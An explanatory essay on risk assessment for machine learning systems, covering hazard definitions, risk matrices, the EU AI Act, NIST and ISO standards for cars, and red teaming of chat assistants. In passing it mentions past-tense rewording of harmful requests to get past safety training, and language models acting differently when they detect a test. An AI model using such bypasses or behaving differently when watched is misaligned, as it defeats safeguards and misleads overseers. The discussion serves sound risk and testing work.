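# Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Systems and the Role of Adversarial Testing

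## What risk, hazard and adversarial testing mean for learned systems

Risk assessment means finding out what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is and how bad it would be, so that someone can decide whether to use or change the system. Engineers have long done this for bridges, aircraft and medical devices. It is harder for a machine learning system, because a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit the examples its builders collected, and the builders never write its behaviour down as rules. Much of the evidence about how such systems fail now comes from adversarial testing, which is any deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail.

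Risk assessment covers systems as different as a car's pedestrian detector and a chat assistant. The detector picks out people in camera images and triggers the brakes, and it can fail fatally even when nobody is attacking it. The assistant is a language model that answers questions from the public. Some people will try to get around its safeguards, the measures its developer has added to keep people from using a capable model for harm. These safeguards are training the model to refuse certain requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and account bans.

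### Harm, hazard and risk

Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) keeps an in-house glossary, the *Risk Lexicon*, because "risk", "hazard" and "harm" each have several definitions. A convenient set of definitions comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Work on AI often adds damage to rights. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) bases its list of dangers partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and one of its examples is the arrest of an innocent person after a face recognition error.

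A hazard is a potential source of harm. A pedestrian detector that misses people in low sun is a hazard even when nobody is crossing the road. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is how probable or frequent the harm is. Assessors state likelihood in words (such as "remote"), in bands or in numbers. Risk combines likelihood and severity, so the same fault can be a serious risk in a car and almost none in an app that sorts photos.

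Likelihood itself has parts. For ISO/IEC it depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a car meets a pedestrian in its path under low sun twice a year, that the detector misses one such person in a hundred, and that the driver fails to brake in one out of ten of those misses. Then:

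2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 collisions per car per year

That risk is small for one car, but across 100,000 cars it comes to 200 collisions a year. A driver squinting into the same sun as the camera will probably brake late more often than the average driver, so calculating with the average rate would underestimate the risk.

Assessors usually work in a cycle. They ask who will use the system, what for, and in what predictable ways people will misuse it, and then identify hazards. They analyse each hazard by estimating its likelihood and severity, and evaluate the risk by comparing it with the level they will tolerate. If the risk is too high, they treat it and repeat the cycle, since a fix can introduce new hazards. ISO/IEC rank design changes first among treatments, guards second, and warnings to the user last. For the detector, that might mean adding a second kind of sensor, then slowing the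 car automatically in glare, then putting a warning in the manual.

The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk. It is rarely zero, and the guide does not require it to be. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. Evaluation is therefore partly a judgement about what risks people should have to accept, and testing cannot settle that. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence, describes much the same cycle for general-purpose AI, centred on governance, meaning the arrangements that determine who is accountable for each decision. The report found no established way to check, before release, whether a developer had accepted too much risk.

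### What changes when a component is learned

An engineer can specify how hard the brakes in the same car must grip at a given speed and distance, and a tester can check the code against that specification. Nobody can specify "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so the engineers use a large set of labelled pictures instead, with gaps that nobody has mapped. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, a paper by Smith, Martinez and colleagues from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, therefore recommends that assessors inspect the training data and compare it with samples from the place where the system will work.

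Developers routinely check a learned component by measuring its accuracy on examples held back from training, but this does not close those gaps. As Tan and colleagues point out, the check assumes that the examples follow the same distribution as the inputs the system meets in use, and outside the laboratory they often don't. They give the example of a cleaning robot, which meets a fairly narrow range of inputs in a flat but has to cope with weather, seasons and rough ground in a park.

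Learned systems also fail differently. A brake can fail because a pad wears out, and a conventional program can fail because someone typed a minus sign for a plus, but a pedestrian detector can miss a person even when no part is worn and the code has no errors. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports miss rates for several pedestrian detectors by pose and viewing angle. The detectors missed people more often when an obstacle hid any of the body's joints, when the person stood side-on, and when the person's legs were together, a common pose among people waiting at a crossing.

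*AegisBench* (2026) gives a starker example. It tests detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images, using artificially darkened versions of the images. At the mildest level of darkening, on one dataset, one detector still found 45% of the people while another found none, so the images still contained information that the second detector could not use. Retraining with darkened images recovered only part of the lost performance, and the paper suggests that the camera may account for some of the rest. In drones and cars alike, these failures come from the input, the training data and the sensor together, so inspecting the code for mistakes would not reveal them.

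No one can reliably trace a learned system's fault to a particular part, either. A mechanic can take apart a failed brake and find the leaking seal. But a large language model spreads its knowledge across billions of adjustable numbers or more, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Safety engineers prefer to estimate a failure rate for each part and combine these into a rate for the whole machine, but a learned component has no obvious parts to start from.

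Finally, learned systems keep changing, so an assessment of an earlier version is still evidence about the current one, but weaker evidence than an old assessment of a bridge would be about that bridge. Developers retrain and update models, and some systems continue learning from new data after release. These changes can have unexpected side effects. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely changed. The way people use a system also changes, and new users may ask questions that the developer never tested.

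### Where a frequency works and where it doesn't

Tesla's driver-assistance system, which is sold as "Full Self-Driving" and relies on cameras alone, is a real example of the car case. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after the company reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Fortune's *Fog dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) reports that one of them killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, when NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis, its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, among about 2.4 million vehicles.

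No one attacked those cars, and low sun does not adapt to exploit the detector's weaknesses. As long as the roads, cars and software stay roughly the same, last year's failures per million kilometres are a decent guide to next year's, so it is natural to state the likelihood as a frequency.

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires knowing how far the cars drove in glare and dust. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. Tesla has since changed the software meant to detect when the cameras can't see clearly, so the crash record partly describes an earlier version of the system. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. More and better data would ease these measurement problems.

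For the chat assistant, testers often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that a judge counts as successful. Even a low rate can leave a persistent attacker likely to succeed. If the rate is 1% and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because attackers adapt to the defences they meet and can share any wording that works. Bengio and colleagues mention a finding that putting a harmful request in the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. Logs of ordinary use from before anyone had thought of that trick would have contained little evidence of it.

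An estimate of the likelihood of harm from the assistant therefore means little without a threat model, which states who might attack or misuse the system and with what aims, skills and resources. Bored teenagers and a funded group of chemists have very different chances of getting past the same safeguards. There may also be no past cases of the gravest misuses to count. Numerical estimates can still help, but they rest on assumptions about people, who may adapt to the safeguards.

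Accidents and attacks are not perfectly separate. Smith and colleagues show a T-shirt whose specially made pattern hides its wearer from a person detector, and a chat assistant can give a patient dangerous advice without anyone intending harm. Car makers do separate the two formally. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) assesses a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator. The safety standard it uses covers foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes deliberate attacks, so an attack like the T-shirt would be left to the security team.

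### The kinds of adversarial test

The best-known kind of adversarial testing is red teaming, in which a team acts as an attacker or a harmful user, often without a fixed script. Smith and colleagues recommend starting with the goal of the assessment and a threat model. The team, which should include machine learning specialists, then gathers what it can about the system and looks for where an outsider could reach the learned component or its data. It plans attacks, carries them out, and works out how each success would affect the whole system, since fooling a car's detector matters much less if a second sensor still stops the car.

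Programs can also generate attacks. A program can attack an image classifier by altering pixels, by amounts too small for a person to see, until the classifier's answer changes. A language model can attack a chat assistant by rewriting a refused request thousands of times and keeping the versions that the assistant answers.

Searches for failure scenarios do not assume an attacker. A program varies the conditions in a simulator, such as where and how fast a pedestrian steps out, and looks for combinations that end in a collision. A related method, DeepXplore, which Borg and colleagues describe, changes an input until several similar driving networks disagree. At least one of them must be wrong, so the method can find errors without anyone labelling the right answer beforehand.

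In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses. The company gets a wider range of people and ideas than a staff team has, but less control over what the outsiders look at.

All of these methods deliberately search for failures. One successful attempt proves that a fault exists, but the share of attempts that succeed is weak evidence of how often the fault will occur in ordinary use, because the testers were trying to trigger it.

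Benchmarks give every system the same fixed set of questions or tasks, which makes scores comparable, whereas a red team can follow up whatever looks promising in the system it is testing. Capability tests measure what a model can do without safeguards. For the chat assistant, a benchmark might count refusals across 500 set harmful requests. A capability test might check whether a version without refusal training can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. A red team would try to get that guidance out of the version on sale. The red team's success matters much less if the capability test shows that the model cannot give useful guidance. People use "red teaming" for all three, which causes confusion.

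The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The paper credits the National Security Agency with bringing red teams to computer security in the 1980s, but the practice is older. In 1971 and 1972, the US Defense Intelligence Agency let test teams attack one of its shared computer systems, and they took control of it from a remote terminal. AI developers took up red teaming in earnest after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. The purpose of red teaming is still disputed. *From Firewalls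 to Frontiers* (2025) treats it as a branch of computer security, while *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls for a broader habit of questioning a project's assumptions.

### Where the views part

Assessors use this vocabulary in quite different methods. Some place each hazard on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands. Others write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nearly all assessors include adversarial tests, but they disagree about how far to rely on the results.

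A test that finds no failure, called a null result, can be read in different ways. If a red team spends two weeks on the chat assistant and finds no failures, the safeguards may be strong, or the team may have lacked time, skill or access. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, but people disagree about how much reassurance a null result still provides and what would increase it.

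Another question is whether test results carry over to real use. A simulated sunset can differ from a real one, and testers who play criminals may not act as criminals would. The same survey reports that language models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in each.

The third is whether findings alter decisions. Majumdar and colleagues argue that unless an organisation tracks what its red team finds, fixes it and checks the fix, the exercise is only for show. Releasing an assistant with a known flaw is sometimes the right decision, provided the company took the flaw into account when making it.

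## Risk management standards and the risk matrix

A bank that puts a chat assistant on its website already manages other risks, such as fraud, fires and lawsuits. One view is that it should put the assistant through the same cycle of risk assessment and treatment. The general standard for this is ISO 31000, last revised in 2018, which is meant to fit any organisation and any kind of risk.

### The case for a general process

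The bank's directors have one budget, and they cannot compare risks if the security team reports attack success rates, the lawyers report open claims and the engineers report error rates. A shared register with the same columns for every risk requires each team to describe its risks in the same terms. *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, proposes a similar approach. It announced a draft guide under which organisations would state technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against non-technical ones. The draft covers AI, which NIST now calls "super intelligence".

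A general process also makes someone accountable. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires top management to assign responsibilities and the organisation to keep records of its risk assessments. Outside auditors can certify compliance. Bank regulators want much the same. OCC (2026), a framework from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gives examiners a list of things to look at when a bank uses AI for customer service or lending, including permitted uses, risk classification, testing and independent challenge.

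The best argument, though, is that a register can include harms that nobody can yet measure. For example, some of the bank's customers may come to trust the assistant so much that they stop checking its advice about their pensions. There is no good metric for this, so a method that accepts only numbers would leave it out, in effect scoring it zero. A register can record it as "serious, likelihood unknown, head of customer service to review in March". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) recommends that organisations document the risks they cannot measure, and warns that such risks might be either high or low.

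These requirements are procedural, so a bank can name an owner for every risk, fill in every column and still misjudge the risks. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is much stronger evidence that the bank runs a proper management system than that the assistant's residual risk is low.

### Risk to whom

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guide, applies the ISO 31000 process to AI. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) adapts the ISO 31000 definition, treating risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can also be positive or negative. Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act excludes positive effects by defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

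The definitions can lead to different assessments of the same system. Suppose the bank also uses a language model to screen job applicants, and the model marks down people whose CVs have gaps because of illness. Most of them never find out why they were rejected, so the bank loses little. If its stated objectives are about profit and reputation, it could honestly record a small risk in an ISO 31000 assessment. If it chose to add fair treatment to its objectives, it would record a large one. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whatever the bank's objectives are.

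Like the Act, the draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its scope clause excludes the management of risks faced by organisations. A company that already follows ISO 31000 will therefore have to redo some of its risk management work to cover risks to the people its AI systems affect.

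### What the AI Act requires, and when

Article 9 of the Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes tools for hiring, education and access to essential services. A general chat assistant usually falls outside it, while the bank's hiring tool falls inside. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It has to:

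- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- estimate and evaluate those risks, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- add further risks that come to light from monitoring after release;
- adopt measures against them, until it judges the residual risk acceptable.

The Act leaves providers to judge what level of risk is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC's draft requires them to set objective criteria for that judgement but specifies no acceptable levels, and the NIST framework doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance either. This is reasonable because a tolerable error rate for a hiring tool has little to do with a tolerable one for a medical device. But two providers with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable, and both comply.

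The duties for high-risk systems have not started. They were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but EU lawmakers amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. One reason for the delay was to have standards and guidelines ready before the duties apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

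The risk management standard may not be ready in time. The draft has been at the enquiry stage, in which national members comment and vote, since 7 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, about eight months before the first deadline. Germany's public consultation, listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), closed on 11 November. Even after publication, companies that follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply with the Act only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

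To speed up publication, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional rule that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then addressed only in the next version. If prEN 18228 skips the vote, its first edition could go into use with experts' objections still unresolved.

The United States framework is voluntary and is also being revised. Version 1.0 has four functions: govern (set responsibilities), map (describe the context and find risks), measure, and manage (prioritise and act). On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps these functions. In July 2025 the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing such references could lead organisations to overlook unmeasured harms,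 because a general process covers these harms only if somebody thinks to write them down, and many organisations rely on a framework's examples to remind them.

### Where adversarial testing comes in

None of these texts makes red teaming a duty for the bank's hiring tool or its chat assistant, though several come close.

| Text | Force | Adversarial testing | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
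| ISO 31000 | Voluntary guidance | One possible source of evidence | Informs the analysis of likelihood and consequences |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | Optional | As in ISO 31000 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, certifiable | One way to meet the requirement to verify and validate a system | The organisation compares it with its own criteria |
| NIST framework 1.0 | Voluntary | A suggestion in the companion material | The organisation documents it and uses it to improve the system |
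| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law, for high-risk systems | Testing is a duty, with the method left open | The provider uses it to choose risk measures |

Article 9 requires the provider to test before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. That wording suits an error rate better than an open-ended red-team exercise. Article 15 comes closer to requiring adversarial testing. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, and it lists the attacks to guard against where appropriate, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A provider would probably have to try some of those attacks to show that a system resists them. The Act explicitly mentions adversarial testing only in its separate rules for the riskiest general-purpose models.

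The draft European standard may widen this slightly. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse much as the Act does, but adds a note that the misuse can be intentional. Ordinary risk management could then cover deliberate attempts to trick the hiring tool, whereas the car safety standard that Borg and colleagues used for their pedestrian brake excludes deliberate attacks. The draft places its testing clause between risk evaluation and risk control, which fits Article 9's use of tests to help choose the measures. A companion draft on cybersecurity, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reached the enquiry stage in the same month.

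NIST gives the fullest guidance on what to do with findings. Its 2024 profile for generative AI, which Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints, consists largely of suggested actions, including red teaming. The profile also recommends analyzing red-team results further before using them in governance decisions. This is sensible, but the bank would still have to work out what the analysis should consist of.

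ISO/IEC does not yet offer companies a recognised red-teaming method, but it is writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* came out in November 2025 and applies existing software-testing standards to AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is about red teaming, and its planned contents include terminology, attack vectors, and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment. ISO/IEC registered that project in April 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. A working group has drafted ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which covers systems that turn text prompts into text. It lists red teaming as a method and builds on the unfinished Part 7.

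NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which gives testers common names for the attacks they tried. It doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so one company can report that it "red-teamed the assistant" after an afternoon's work and another can report the same after three months.

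### A risk matrix for the chat assistant

The texts do not specify how to combine likelihood and severity. Many organisations use a risk matrix, which the US Department of Defense included in a safety standard as early as 1984. None of the standards above requires a matrix, but it takes little effort, and a committee can fill it in during a meeting.

To build one for the bank's assistant, the assessor first decides what she is rating. Here it is the chance that a given kind of event happens at least once in a year, across all users, and the loss if it does. ("Unlikely" means nothing without a period and a population.) She then splits likelihood and severity into bands and gives each cell a level:

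| Likelihood in a year | Loss under €10,000 | €10,000 to €100,000 | Over €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

Next she decides what each level triggers. Say the bank must fix a High before launch, a named manager may accept a Medium for three months, and a Low just goes on record. Finally she places the hazards. Here are three, with invented figures:

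- The assistant shows one customer another customer's account details. Likelihood 9%, loss €90,000: Medium.
- The assistant promises refunds that the bank then has to honour. Likelihood 11%, loss €11,000: High.
- A criminal gang talks the assistant into helping it empty accounts. Likelihood 0.5%, loss €50 million: Medium.

The bank will fix the refund promises first. Now multiply likelihood by loss to get the expected loss for each:

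- Account details: 0.09 × 90,000 = €8,100
- Refunds: 0.11 × 11,000 = €1,210
- Criminal gang: 0.005 × 50,000,000 = €250,000

The only hazard rated High has the smallest expected loss of the three. The expected loss from the leak of account details is nearly seven times as large, and that from the gang is over 200 times as large.

The leak and the refunds share a severity band, so the grid treats €90,000 and €11,000 as equal, and the small gap between 9% and 11% decides the ranking. If the assessor had split likelihood at 8% or 12%, both risks would have been in the same cell. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel criticize matrices because their rankings depend on arbitrary choices about the width of the bands. The gang raises a different problem, because the top severity band has no upper limit and a loss of €50 million counts the same as one of €100,001.

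### Cox's critique and the reply to it

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox worked out how general these faults are. One is poor resolution. The middle cell of the bank's grid gives the same label to expected losses from €100 to €10,000. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%.

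The bank's grid does somewhat better than that. Every High in it has an expected loss above €1,000 and every Low has one below €1,000, so a High is always larger than a Low. Cox thinks a matrix should achieve at least this, and badly drawn ones don't. But the guarantee doesn't extend to Medium hazards, whose expected losses range from almost nothing to no upper limit. If hazards fell evenly across the nine cells, only two in nine pairs of hazards would consist of a High and a Low.

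Cox's other main result is that a risk matrix can rank risks in reverse order. Take a two-by-two grid, with likelihood and severity both on a scale from 0 to 1 and both split at 0.5. Suppose more frequent hazards are less severe, so that the two values always add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both scales, so the grid rates it Low, and its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is rated Medium, but its risk is only 0.035. Under this assumption every Low is a bigger risk than every Medium, so choosing between a Low and a Medium at random would identify the bigger risk more often than following the grid.

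A chat assistant's hazards fit this pattern, ranging from frequent and trivial to rare and severe. An assistant may give someone the wrong opening hours every day and never help anyone commit a serious crime. Cox found risk matrices to be "worse than useless" for hazards like these.

Defenders reply that this criticism overlooks the purpose of a matrix, which is to make risks visible and help managers discuss them and sort them into rough groups. One defender is Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, whose *What's Right with Risk Matrices?* (2018) answers Cox's title. Defenders can add that Cox's test needs exact figures, while assessors use a matrix when they don't have them. An assessor who knew that the leak had a 9% chance of costing €90,000 would just multiply the two numbers and wouldn't need a matrix.

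This is a fair defence of one use of the matrix. When a lawyer calls a leak "unlikely" and an engineer calls it "likely", the grid exposes their disagreement, which is useful even if the final colour isn't. The defence fails when the colours alone determine what happens next, as when the bank must fix every High risk before launch but may leave a Medium one for three months. Without exact figures, the ranking may still be wrong, and nobody will notice if it is. Rough numerical ranges would at least show that the gang belongs at the top of the list, though these estimates have their own problems.

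### What a red-team finding should do to a cell

Suppose a red team gets the assistant to reveal another customer's account details. Before the test, the assessor had guessed that this hazard had a 1% to 10% likelihood. She now knows that it can happen, but not how often it will.

Even with a measured success rate, a hazard's cell in the matrix depends far more on the threat model than on the test. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 works and, for simplicity, that attempts are independent. If people make 10 attempts on the live service in a year, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which keeps the hazard in the middle band with a rating of Medium. With 11 attempts the chance is 10.5%, and the rating becomes High. No bank can forecast the number of attempts that closely, and with 1,000 attempts a success is practically certain.

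Moving a hazard up one band whenever a red team finds an example would penalise honest testing. A bank that tested thoroughly would have higher risk ratings than a bank that barely tested, even if their assistants were identical.

A finding is often better evidence of severity than of likelihood. If the team extracted one customer's balance, the original €90,000 estimate may be about right. If it extracted 10,000 customers' records in an hour, the assessor should move the hazard to the right-hand column, whatever she thinks about likelihood. For likelihood, she can record a range of bands and the assumption behind each end of it, such as "1% to 10% if only curious customers try, over 10% if the method appears on a forum". ISO 31000 partly supports this approach, because it lists confidence levels among the things a risk analysis should consider. An ordinary matrix has no place for them, so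 she has to record them in the register next to it.

The bank may not need to decide which cell of the matrix the leak belongs in. If engineers can close the leak in a day, they should do so, because arguing over whether it is Medium or High would take longer. The cell matters when the fix is expensive or when the only fix is to withdraw the assistant. The decision then depends on how many people will attack the service and how skilled they are, and the red team's report contains little about either.

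## Safety engineering standards for learned components

To protect the bank from the criminal gang, a safety engineer would first ask what the chat assistant can do. If it can move money, ordinary code can hold any transfer above €200 until a member of staff approves it. The assistant is still as easy to manipulate, but the system is much safer because the gang gains little by manipulating it.

For all learned components, safety engineers treat a hazard as a property of a whole system in a stated environment, so a pedestrian detector is not safe or unsafe on its own. ISO 21448, the international standard on driving functions (ISO, 2022), defines a hazard as resulting from hazardous behaviour "at the vehicle level". Under this definition, the hazard is a car that drives on towards a person, and the detector's misses are one possible cause.

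Engineers can make such a component safer without understanding how it works internally. A car maker can limit where the car drives itself to the conditions engineers designed the system for, such as motorways in daylight. These conditions are called the operational design domain. The car maker can add other protections around the detector, such as a radar that also triggers the brakes, and can control how the detector is built, from the choice of training pictures to the final tests.

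These standards work best when the operating environment can be specified. A motorway has lanes, speed limits and few pedestrians, but the public can type anything into a chat assistant, so most of the protection has to come from limits on what the assistant can do.

### Failure rates for hardware, rigour for software

The parent standard in this field is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. It covers equipment that people rely on to prevent harm, such as a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high. ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. Both standards deal with malfunctions and treat hardware very differently from software.

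*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* quotes ISO 26262's definition of random hardware failures, which "can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and follow a probability distribution. Engineers can therefore estimate a failure rate for each chip and set a target for the whole circuit. At the strictest level of ISO 26262, the target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

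Software doesn't wear out, but a line of code with a wrong sign gives the wrong answer every time a certain input reaches it, in every car of that model. ISO 26262 calls this a systematic failure, which has a definite cause that can be removed only by a change such as one to the design or production process. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard considers both random and systematic failures for hardware, but only systematic failures for software.

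Developers following ISO 26262 don't assign software a failure rate. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the principle used instead, that the residual risk from software failures will be acceptably low if developers work with enough rigour. They count 83 methods in the software part of the standard, including coding guidelines, inspections and several kinds of test. The principle assumes that a good process produces good code, and the standard doesn't require a measured error rate to check that assumption.

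### How ISO 26262 sets the level of rigour

How much rigour is enough depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D. To find it, an engineer imagines that a function fails in a particular driving situation and rates three things:

- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well kill);
- exposure, from E1 (a very rare situation) to E4 (one that takes up more than a tenth of driving time);
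- controllability, from C1 (nearly every driver could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten could).

The standard gives the level in a lookup table, but adding the three digits produces the same answer. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

As an illustration, a fault that stops a car from braking for pedestrians in town might be rated S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. With an attentive driver, controllability might be C2, so the total is 9 and the level is C. Without a driver, controllability becomes C3 and the level rises to D. If the company then restricts the driverless car to motorways, where pedestrians are rare, exposure might fall to E2 and the level to B, with no change to the brakes or the code.

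Exposure here refers to the driving situation, and none of the three ratings covers how likely the fault is. An ASIL sets how hard the developers must work to make the fault unlikely. It does not estimate risk the way a cell in the bank's matrix does.

### Why a measured error rate fits neither category

Suppose tests show that the pedestrian detector misses the person in 1% of images. The same image will normally produce the same miss every time, so the randomness comes from which images the car encounters, not from parts wearing out, as it can in hardware.

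That makes the miss look more like a systematic failure. But an engineer can correct a wrong sign in conventional code, whereas the detector has no line of code that makes it ignore people in front of a low sun. She can retrain the detector, and it will probably miss fewer people overall, though it will also miss some it used to find. She can't guarantee that retraining will eliminate the misses, and ISO 26262 provides no way to record a 1% miss rate.

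Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the standard still applies to machine learning. They judged which of its recommended software verification and testing methods would still work, giving double weight to the strongly recommended ones. Without a full specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the trained model, about three quarters of the verification methods become unusable, while testing is barely affected. A pedestrian detector has both problems. These shares of methods don't translate into accident rates, but they show that a company can't just follow the usual list.

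*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concludes that engineers can keep their existing methods for analysing the consequences of a failure, because a flaw in the training data or the network produces an incorrect output for some input, as most conventional software faults do. This conclusion seems right, since a missed pedestrian is in the same danger whatever caused the miss. But someone still has to decide how many misses are tolerable, and a standard that treats software faults as things to remove gives little help with that decision.

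ISO 26262 also can't account for a component that has no fault in the usual sense but fails to make sense of its surroundings, according to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). The coming third edition will leave this gap open. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft that went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

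### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 21448 is meant to fill that gap. It covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm from a function that works as built but isn't good enough. It names machine learning as an area where this matters. The current edition dates from 2022, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists a second edition, with the same scope, as a working draft since July 2026.

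The standard explains such harm with two concepts. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system's specification or performance, such as a camera that loses contrast against a bright sky. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that exposes the shortcoming. In one of ISO's examples, a car on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weak recognition is the insufficiency, and whatever made this sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

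Dangerous behaviour requires both a weakness in the system and conditions that expose it. For example, a detector that performs poorly in low sun can make a dangerous mistake when the sun is low but works well at noon. Harm also depends on whether anyone intervenes in time, so the standard counts falling asleep while supervising the car as foreseeable misuse, even though it doesn't cause the car's mistake.

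ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For the pedestrian detector, the four areas might look like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person in dark clothes in front of a low sun | A person crossing at noon in clear weather |
| **Unknown** | A combination nobody has thought of, which the detector misses | A combination nobody has thought of, which it handles well |

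Engineers deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the design or restricting the car's use, and then testing again. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from an association that writes vehicle-testing standards, describes this as a highly iterative process. Engineers have to find an unknown hazardous scenario before they can deal with it in the same way.

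Some hazardous scenarios will always stay unknown, so the company also needs a way to judge their total risk. It can use traffic statistics to set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per million kilometres. It then sets a validation target, such as a number of hours driven without hazardous behaviour, as evidence that the car meets the criterion. For fatal crashes, the required test distance can be hundreds of millions of kilometres, which is one reason engineers look for quicker ways to find hazardous scenarios.

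### From a missed image to a collision

A detector's miss rate per image doesn't translate directly into a collision rate. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a person steps out 18 metres ahead. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop:

13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 12 metres

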